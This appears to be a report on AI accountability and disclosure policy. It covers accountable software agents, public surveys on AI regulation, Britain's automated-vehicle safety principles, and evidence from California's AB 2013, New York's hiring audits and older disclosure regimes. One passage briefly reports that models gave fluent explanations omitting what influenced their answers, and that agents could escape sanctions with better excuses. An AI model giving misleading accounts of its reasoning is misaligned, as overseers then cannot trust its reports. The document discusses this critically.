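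Audits differ most in the consequences of failing them. Under the UN regulation on automated driving, a manufacturer whose safety management system fails its audit can't get its vehicles approved. A company that commissions a voluntary audit can usually keep a bad report to itself and do nothing about it. That auditor can ask questions and reach a judgement, but is a weak forum in Bovens's terms because the company doesn't have to face any consequences. A law could change this fairly simply by requiring that the regulator receive each report on the same day as the company, and by setting a deadline for fixing the problems the auditor found.

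### Agents that give an account of themselves

In all these arrangements, people answer questions about machines, but Cranefield and Oren want software agents to answer some of these questions themselves. Their process follows much the same steps as Bovens's, but instead of a sanction it can end in a remedy, such as correcting the error or changing procedures to prevent it from happening again.

Suppose a restaurant's purchasing agent orders fish from a supplier's delivery agent, and the fish arrives three hours late. The purchasing agent asks for an explanation, and the delivery agent replies that a bridge was closed. Asked when it learned of the closure, it replies that it checks the roads only at midnight. The purchasing agent could then ask it to check before each departure, or order from another supplier. This exchange could take less than a second, and it is useful even if nobody is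 punished.

To take part in accountability, an agent would need abilities that current logs don't provide. It would have to know whom it must answer to and for what. Before anything goes wrong, it would have to decide which information to keep. It would also need to recognise when to demand an account from someone else, and to change its plans in response to criticism.

Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, because it wants to avoid sanctions. They note that accountability makes people overcautious, but think rational agents that can reason about accountability should not have this weakness. That seems optimistic, because an agent can avoid sanctions by giving a better excuse as well as by performing better. In the experiments with hints, models gave fluent explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. Cranefield and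 Oren take a useful historical distinction from Day and Klein. Athenian politicians gave persuasive accounts of their conduct to an assembly, while auditors checked a steward's figures against clear standards. An agent's account should be like the steward's, with each statement tied to a log entry that someone else can check.

### Whether a machine can be accountable

An agent like this could meet much of Bovens's definition, but it is doubtful whether it can face consequences. Retraining the agent or switching it off may prevent another late delivery, but it is hard to see how the agent is worse off in the way that a fined company or a jailed manager is.

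Companies, like machines, feel nothing, but the law can still hold them to account. A company owns things it can lose, and people with a stake in it lose too. A machine could in principle also have its own money. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they worried that manufacturers would escape liability. The worry was fair, because a company could give a robot a small fund, let the fund pay when the robot hurts someone, and keep the profits elsewhere.

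The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's actual policy didn't allow that, and it refused to pay. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and in February 2024 ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

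If the tribunal had accepted the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money, and Air Canada would have had no reason to correct it. For now, an agent's account of its actions should be judged by whether it helps a person or a company answer for the harm. A delivery agent that can accurately state why it was late makes its owner easier to hold responsible, as long as nobody treats the agent's apology as sufficient. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gets this about right. Under the Act, a car can "commit" a traffic infraction, and the minister then sends the penalty notice to the company.

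## What the public expects

In surveys, people ask for laws, regulators and a way to appeal somewhat more often than for information about AI. They also want explanations, but how highly they rank explanations depends a lot on how the pollster asks.

### What people in Britain say they want

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, ran the most useful British survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, some of them by phone. They asked about eight specific uses of AI as well as AI in general.

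People could choose any number of answers to a question about what would make them more comfortable with AI. The table shows three of those answers alongside the results of two other questions.

| Demand | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator able to act | It is important that government or regulators, not just companies, can stop the use of a product that risks serious harm | 88% |
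| Laws | Laws and regulation would make them more comfortable | 72% |
| Someone to complain to | Procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable | 65% |
| Explanation | An explanation should always accompany a decision | 62% |
| Information | Information on how AI systems made decisions about them would make them more comfortable | 61% |

Only the 72%, 65% and 61% figures come from the same question, so only they can be ranked fairly against each other. The 88% figure is probably high partly because few people would defend leaving a seriously harmful product in use.

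*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, found that 62% of people supported laws on AI in a November 2022 survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain. Support was higher in the second survey, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the two surveys questioned different people and only the second included Northern Ireland. The research organisation NatCen, which carried out the second survey, found that people across the political spectrum wanted laws.

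The researchers told people that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI system made a decision, then asked them to weigh explanations against accuracy. Only 8% put accuracy first, while 62% always wanted an explanation. But that 62% seems to include the 37% of the public who thought humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. If so, only about a quarter of the public wanted machines to decide and always explain. The larger group didn't want machines to decide at all, so better explanations of machine decisions wouldn't satisfy them.

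People's worries also varied with the use. For each one, the researchers offered a list of possible concerns, and for five uses the list included both of these:

| Use of AI | Hard to understand how it reaches decisions | Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 57% | 66% |
| Predicting cancer risk from a scan | 41% | 50% |
| Mental health chatbots | 44% | 46% |
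| Deciding who can get welfare benefits | 54% | 52% |
| Predicting whether someone will repay a loan | 54% | 48% |

The two-point gaps could be chance, but the larger ones make sense. If Anna knows why she was refused, she can correct a record or apply again, whereas someone hit by a driverless car first needs to know who will pay.

While 93% of people had heard of driverless cars, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan applicants and 18% had heard of AI that assesses benefit claims, so many were giving first impressions. Low awareness may therefore hide some of the demand for explanations.

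More recent polls show similar results. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

### Other countries

The largest international study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Only 43% thought current regulation was adequate, according to a press release reprinted in Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

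In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of people in a nationally representative survey said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.

So the demand for regulation isn't limited to Britain. But these answers reveal little about what people want regulation to do. Someone who thinks the government has done too little may be worried about jobs or data centres, and may not care whether a chatbot's answers can be explained.

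### What people made of "careful and competent" driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write safety principles for deciding whether a car can drive itself. The principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Before drafting the principles, the government commissioned research into what the public makes of that phrase.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people. The researchers held one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers from each of three places: Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a rural community in Norfolk. Participants questioned an expert, discussed accident figures and sorted driving scenarios.

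Participants mostly described careful and competent drivers by their behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, following the rules and being considerate. They disagreed about how common such drivers are. In Stirling, one non-driver thought half of all drivers qualified, while others wanted automated cars to match or beat the top 5% of drivers. None of the Leicester non-drivers thought most drivers were careful and competent. Some participants found the phrase "careful and competent" too vague to be a standard, and one called it "quite woolly".

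The share of participants who considered careful and competent driving a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. A graph that placed this standard above average driving seems to have helped. The researchers concluded that people accepted the benchmark only when it was clear that it exceeded the standard of an average driver.

It is less clear how far the benchmark is above the average human driver. The researchers recommended criteria that equate it with "the very best drivers". In its consultation, the government says only that the benchmark is higher than the average, and it counts drunk and distracted drivers in that average. A car could comfortably beat that average and still drive much worse than the best humans, so some participants may have endorsed a stricter standard than the one they will get.

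A separate survey suggests that many people would want a stricter one. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by one of the companies that ran the workshops, reports how many people would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety:

| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
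| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, nevertheless proposes the equal standard. The Department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that the UN regulation uses the same benchmark, and that extra requirements would delay cars likely to save lives. Those are good reasons, but if nearly two-thirds of people won't ride in a car that only just meets the standard, their reluctance will delay the benefits too.

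Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department replied that early British fleets would be too small to provide statistically significant results. For the same reason, a short record without a fatal crash is weak evidence of safety.

### What happened to explainability

In 2025 the Department asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. Respondents listed qualities they expected specifically of automated vehicles, including "transparent and risk-based decision taking".

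The draft has ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
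10. suit the territory where it operates.

None of them requires a vehicle or its maker to explain a decision. The fifth comes closest, since it includes signalling clearly and behaving in ways other road users understand. That would help a cyclist predict what the car will do next, but an investigator would still need another way to find out why it braked for a plastic bag.

The Department deliberately left out explainability, saying it is "best dealt with elsewhere". It gave the same reason for leaving out cyber resilience, but named another document that sets out its approach to that. It did not say where it would deal with explainability.

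The omission follows from the principles' purpose, which the Department says is to help ministers judge whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally. Other parts of the Act cover incidents and investigations. The omission is partly reasonable, because a car, like many human drivers, can drive well without being able to explain its decisions. But ministers also have to judge how a car will behave in untested situations, and knowing why it behaved as it did in the tests would help. The Department's own researchers pointed out that developers may need to provide evidence of how their systems interpret the road and choose a response. Until the Department decides where explainability belongs, manufacturers can't know what they will have to explain or to whom.

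The workshops give the Department some support. Participants had to choose the one kind of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle is safe:

| Type of evidence | Participants (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audits | 35 |
| Real-world safety results | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
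| Clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

People may still value explanations. The question was about proof of safety, and somebody who wants an auditor to confirm that a car is safe may also want to know why it hit them. Leicester's non-drivers also wanted the car to tell passengers what it was doing.

Participants distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers. They also said they might not read all the safety data, but that having it available built trust. This is another argument for publishing the data by default.

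### What surveys cannot show

Demand for each safeguard probably looks stronger when people can choose as many as they like from a long list. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's question about comfort, people could choose every safeguard listed, and 61% chose information about decisions. In the workshops, participants could choose only one kind of evidence, and explanations got six of 84 votes. These results don't contradict each other, because the questions and samples were different.

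People don't necessarily use the information they ask for, either. In a 2014 study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Someone refused a loan has more reason to read the explanation, but a general notice about how a bank uses AI may well go largely unread.

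Attitudes to AI are also a poor guide to whether people use it. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 members of the British public. In it, 48% said they would rather avoid AI, yet more expected to use it in future (43%) than not (26%). In the Melbourne study, 66% of people already used AI fairly regularly, although more than half were unwilling to trust it. Some may use it only for tasks where mistakes don't matter much, or because their employer expects it. High use is therefore poor evidence that people are satisfied with the safeguards.

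Attitudes influence some people's behaviour. RAi UK reports that a June 2026 poll of 2,055 UK adults found that people were choosing to limit their use of AI tools.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a survey from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 76% of UK respondents wanted clear labels on AI-generated content immediately, and 70% wanted AI companies held legally accountable for negative outcomes. Yet 56% thought policymakers should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences, so both sides of the argument over regulation could quote the survey accurately.

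Answers can also change with experience. In another report, DG Cities found that the share of participants who thought self-driving vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% before a live trial to 83.6% after it. But only 29.9% of people in the company's national survey thought so, which means the participants were unusually optimistic to begin with. A ride might do less to persuade sceptics, who are less likely to volunteer for one.

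### How the law compares

The table compares the main demands with the duties in force in early December 2026.

| What people say they want | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| To know when they are dealing with a machine | Largely matches: notices have been compulsory since August | Falls short: no general duty |
| Reasons for a decision | Matches for fully automated decisions; mostly falls short if a human makes the final decision | Partly matches: people must get information about significant automated decisions, but how much is unsettled |
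| Someone to complain to | Partly matches: people can contest automated decisions, but a complaint under the AI Act need not lead to a ruling | Partly matches: people can contest automated decisions, but must work out which regulator to approach |
| A regulator able to act | Partly matches: authorities can enforce the bans and the rules for general-purpose models, but most high-risk duties are still to come | Falls short: no general AI regulator, and the powers over self-driving cars are mostly not yet in operation |
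| Independent checks | Falls short for most sensitive uses, where providers will assess themselves | Falls short: no general duty |

British policy differs most from what the public wants in its lack of an AI regulator, which almost nine in ten people want. Britain has also made it easier for companies to automate significant decisions, although 63% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The new rules keep the rights to information and to contest a decision, which most people said would make them more comfortable, but offer much less to the 37% who want humans to make the decisions.

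The EU's notices give people what they ask for, even though experiments suggest that people then trust the sender less.

In some areas, the law goes beyond what these surveys asked about. The EU requires watermarks in synthetic content and summaries of training data, and will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical files for ten years. Few people would think to ask for a technical file, but a regulator needs evidence that a product is harmful in order to stop it, and much of that evidence will be in documents and logs that the public never sees.

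## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Laws that make companies publish audits, reports and data summaries are based on the idea that companies behave better when other people can see what they do. Researchers have tested this idea on restaurants, factories and water suppliers, and more recently on hiring software. Disclosure sometimes works, but less often than its supporters hoped, and one of its most famous reported successes may not have happened.

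### How it could work

The oldest argument is that disclosure deters bad conduct. The American lawyer Louis Brandeis wrote in 1913 that sunlight is "said to be the best of disinfectants". On this view, a company that expects exposure will avoid conduct it would not want reported. If so, companies should start to change once they know that publication is coming, even if hardly anyone reads the result.

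Supporters also expect markets to reward better firms. In a stronger version of this argument, the safest company publishes its record first, the second safest follows so that buyers don't mistake it for a less safe one, and eventually only the worst companies publish nothing. AI developers don't fit this version well. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, came joint last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index and still has plenty of users. Buyers are unlikely to penalize a company for withholding information if they don't know what it could have disclosed.

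The third argument is that disclosure works through intermediaries. Almost nobody reads a licence agreement, but journalists, insurers, rivals and lawyers may read such documents as part of their work and act on what they find. On this view, data that specialists can download and compare are more useful than a simple leaflet for the public.

The best evidence for intermediaries in AI comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) published the error rates of three companies' programs for telling men from women. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) repeated the test about a year after the original measurements. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%, and IBM's from 35% to 17%. Amazon's program, which the first audit hadn't covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. The comparison is imperfect because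 nobody had measured Amazon's earlier rate, and the companies in the first audit may have tuned their programs to a test they now knew. Still, embarrassment seems to have helped, even though the companies themselves had disclosed nothing.

### What the critics say

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers favor disclosure because it seems to cost little and offends few people. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that each new form may be sensible by itself, but people face far too many, understand few, and would mostly prefer advice to data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending.

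This is a strong argument against relying on consumers, but a weaker one against disclosure to specialists, because an insurer with a database of crash reports isn't overwhelmed the way a borrower is. A single letter grade in a restaurant window is also close to the advice that Ben-Shahar and Schneider say people want.

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) argues that even specialists can look inside a system without understanding it, particularly if it changes while they look. An automated benefits system also includes the officials who use it and the contract that governs it, so Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement and not only the code. Disclosure also doesn't give observers the power to make a company change, so a company that feels no shame and has no serious rivals can disclose everything and carry on as before.

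People can sometimes gain the power to act on what is disclosed to them. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) describe Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The site kept workers from sharing what they knew about the clients who commissioned the tasks. Researchers built Turkopticon, a tool that let workers see which clients behaved badly, and the workers used it to push collectively for better jobs. However, these workers could refuse a task, while someone applying for benefits usually has no similar option.

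In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed the idea that transparency produces trust, arguing that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Publishing more doesn't stop people from deceiving, and people may write more evasively when they know the public will read their words. She would rather give people the means to check claims and judge who deserves their trust. In the experiments with AI notices, disclosure made people trust the sender less, which fits her argument. But secrecy makes lies easier to keep up, and her objection is compatible with disclosures that somebody can check.

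Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code, a popular demand, is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. One of their examples is the US visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results because a faulty program had picked about 90% of the winners from the first two days' applicants. Publishing the code wouldn't have let applicants check the draw, because they couldn't tell whether the published program was the one that ran, or whether officials had run it several times and kept the result they liked.

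Cryptography offers another way to check such a draw:

1. Before the draw, the department publishes a "commitment", a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the program and its secret random number without revealing them.
2. It runs the draw, using the secret number together with a public one that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a televised dice roll.
3. It publishes a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows that the result came from the committed program and those numbers, again without revealing the secrets.

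An applicant can then verify that the department followed its own rules without seeing the code. This doesn't show that the rules are fair. A program that correctly applied discriminatory rules would also pass, so somebody still has to examine the rules or test the results. The method is also harder to apply to large AI models. Shen and colleagues list cryptographic proofs about training data as a subject for further research.

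### California's training-data law

Shen and colleagues identify three ways a disclosure law can fail. The information may not fit the law's purpose, nobody may enforce the law, or companies may comply without changing what they do. Their main example is California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the law applies to systems released since January 2022, and the summary must cover 12 categories of information.

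The law's supporters hoped it would serve several purposes, which require different information. A legislative committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what was in the data. Another committee hoped the law would reduce bias and ease copyright and privacy problems, and trade unions wanted workers to know about the data behind software that might evaluate them.

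| What someone wants to do | What AB 2013 provides | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a model trained on their drawing | A statement of whether the data include copyrighted material | A way to look up a particular work |
| Avoid products trained on personal data | A statement of whether the data include personal information | The same statement, if it is true and there are alternatives |
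| Check whether the data represent people like them | The sources of the data | A large random sample, or all of the data |

A summary may still give an illustrator a lead, such as the name of a dataset and the period when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), but that lead is only a starting point.

The mismatch grew as the bill went through the legislature. Opponents worried about trade secrets and vague definitions, and legislators reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of exact sizes.

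The enforcement gap is wider. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The state attorney general can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, where the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because a developer failed to disclose, which is much harder to show than that the developer copied their work. Even then, they can't collect penalties.

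Summaries of training data are also difficult to check. A model can learn from a book without repeating it, so a failure to reproduce the book is only weak evidence that it wasn't used. A model can also combine fragments of other texts into an exact copy of a passage that wasn't in its training data, so a match doesn't prove that the passage was used. Without access to the data, an official would usually have to rely on what the developer says.

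Shen and colleagues judge that none of the data summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is specific enough to protect creators or to lead a developer to change its practices. OpenAI's brief summary says that its data include publicly available material, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google's is similarly brief and covers services from Search to YouTube. It says that the data "may" include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic's is the most detailed.

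Even a perfect summary of a model's training data might not change companies' behavior much. If every good model is trained on most of the internet, a customer who dislikes this has no good model to switch to.

xAI sued California three days before the law took effect. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, summarises its argument that the law destroys trade secrets and compels the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). California's defence on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, is that the law serves an important public interest in transparency. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28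 November, Popular AI reports.

xAI and California both have a reason to exaggerate how informative the summaries are, since xAI's case depends on them helping its rivals and California's on them helping consumers. Summaries as vague as OpenAI's don't seem to help either group much. Even so, Simpson thinks a ruling for xAI could weaken or invalidate transparency laws across the country.

### Are nutrition labels a good model?

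Campaigners for AI disclosure often ask for "nutrition labels" for data, but Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. Two agencies share most of the responsibility for those labels and use different definitions and procedures. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

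Competitors can sue under federal law, but consumers can't. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink that contained very little pomegranate. Shen and colleagues call the suit "successful", though its success was partial. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later.

Labels can also backfire. After American law made companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies risk less by over-reporting than by leaving it out. People with sesame allergies then have fewer foods to choose from. Google's statement that its data "may" include copyrighted material similarly protects Google, because it covers almost anything the company might have used.

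This comparison slightly understates the effect of food labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) found that labels cut the calories people consumed by about 7% and were associated with manufacturers reducing artificial trans fats by about 64%. Lawsuits and local bans were also pushing companies to remove trans fats at the time, so labels don't explain the whole reduction. Still, a company that had to print an embarrassing number could remove the ingredient, and many did. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish any number that would embarrass them.

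### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried something more demanding. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools without an independent audit for racial and sex bias in the past year. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page from the city agency that enforces the law, explains that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. (DCWP is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.)

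The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

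For *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large study of compliance, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as if they were looking for a job. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other criterion, replaces human judgement or overrules it. Employers decide for themselves whether this is true of them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that has nothing to publish from one that is hiding something.

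One employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though not elsewhere. Disclosure changed what this employer did, but nobody knows whether the human recruiters who took over were any fairer.

Employers also have a good reason not to publish their audits. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the fine of up to $1,500 per day for publishing nothing. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. AB 2013 creates the same incentive to withhold information, since a developer that admits to using copyrighted books risks a lawsuit.

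More audits were available by November 2024, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find, from 44 reports, in *Auditing the Audits*. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but that figure counts individual ratios, while the newer one counts every audit with at least one low ratio, and an audit contains many ratios.

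The audits were poor. Some used invented "test data", and one kind of test gave imaginary applicants random scores, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants. Employers could pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from a given employer. Some employers or auditors overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address.

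Missing data was the biggest problem. In 83% of the audits, the ratios excluded applicants who hadn't given their race or sex. Leaving them out can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and 20 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women is 45 of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If the tool advanced all 20, the rate for women is higher than the rate for men.

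Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the real audits. Under the most extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%. Both figures make a published ratio of 0.9 much less reassuring, though neither is an estimate of discrimination.

The city was in a poor position to notice any of this. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and described it as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential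 ones in the same audits. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a bigger budget, a research division and a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote, so the law's effect under a determined regulator is still largely untested.

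### Restaurants, factories and tap water

Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 disclosure policies, most of them American, in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that many were ineffective or counterproductive, often because companies found loopholes or the information was bad. For a policy to work, the information had to fit the routines of both the public and the companies. In the successful cases, people used it in choices they were already making, companies noticed that those choices had changed, and the companies then improved in the way lawmakers intended.

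Restaurant hygiene grades were a common example of disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display an A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection, which diners can read at the door when deciding where to eat. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

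Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the last result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, with better data. Southern California had suffered the state's largest salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The effect on illness disappeared. (Ho is also one of Shen's co-authors, and has long been sceptical of such grades.)

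The higher scores may reflect real improvements, but inspectors can also be tempted to raise a restaurant's score when it falls just short of an A. Handling disputed grades also leaves inspectors less time for filthy kitchens. Shen and colleagues add, citing Ho's earlier work, that enforcing disclosure can take resources away from more serious problems.

Factories provide a second test. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the reports lost an average of about $4 million in stock market value on the day the first national figures were published in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors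 did. Total reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade.

Factories mostly estimate the releases they report. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these estimates with air monitor readings and found that, for some chemicals, the large reported drops didn't show up in the air. Other pollution laws also became stricter in the same period. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but by less than the drop in the official totals.

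The most convincing case, though the least famous, is that of American water suppliers. Since the late 1990s, they have had to tell customers each year what is in their water, and larger suppliers have to mail the report to every household. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those that had to mail the reports cut their violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%. Households can't easily switch water companies, and many presumably threw the report away, so the prospect of having to tell every customer about a violation may have been enough to make suppliers improve, as Brandeis would have predicted. Suppliers take their own samples, which leaves some room for doubt, but the results could be compared with legal limits, and a regulator could act on them.

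### How the losses multiply

Disclosure has to pass through several stages, from a company's records to a consequence, and something can be lost at each one. To see how quickly the losses add up, suppose that 1,000 systems have a hidden fault.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes information about the fault | 60% | 600 |
| The information is accurate and specific | 50% | 300 |
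| Someone who can understand it reads it | 40% | 120 |
| That reader takes it to a regulator or court | 50% | 60 |
| The company has to pay | 50% | 30 |

Only 3% of faults get through every stage and end up costing the company anything, although no single stage's rate looks very low. A law that made every company publish but changed nothing else would raise this to 5%. Raising the rate at every stage to 80% would bring it to about 33%.

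These probabilities also affect deterrence. If fixing a fault costs €1 million and getting caught costs €20 million, a 3% chance of getting caught means an expected cost of €600,000, so a cynical company leaves the fault alone. At 33%, the expected cost is €6.6 million, and the company fixes it. This may explain why a disclosure law seems to do nothing for years and then starts to work after a modest improvement in enforcement.

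The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes only one reader. If two people each have an independent 40% chance of reading the information, the chance that at least one does is 64%. This is a good reason to publish information instead of sending it to a single office.

New York provides rough real figures for two stages. A quarter of the test calls reached DCWP, and the agency spotted one of at least 17 potential problems. If both rates applied to a complaint about a faulty audit, it would have about a 1.5% chance of success. This figure only indicates scale, because the comptroller measured the two rates separately.

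### What the successes have in common

Disclosure seems more likely to change what companies do when the information has a specific user with a decision to make, the data are comparable, someone other than the company verifies them, and the user or a regulator has the power to act.

| Disclosure | Main user | Comparable? | Verified? | Power to act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Yes | By public inspectors | Eat elsewhere | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
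| Toxic releases | Investors, neighbours, journalists | Partly | Weakly | Sell shares, protest | Probably less pollution, by an uncertain amount |
| Water reports | Households, regulator | Yes | Partly | Complain, penalise | 30–44% fewer violations |
| Face analysis audits | Business customers, journalists | Yes | Outsiders ran the tests | Buy elsewhere, embarrass | Much lower error rates |
| Local Law 144 | Job applicants | Barely | Weakly | Very little | Unknown |
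| AB 2013 | Consumers and creators | No | Hardly at all | Very little | None visible so far |

Six cases can't show which condition matters most, and researchers tend to study famous laws. The restaurant grades meet all four conditions and still may have prevented no illness. A hygiene score is only an indirect measure of food safety, as an impact ratio is of fair hiring. A company under pressure will improve the number that people look at, so lawmakers need to choose one that is hard to improve without fixing the real problem.

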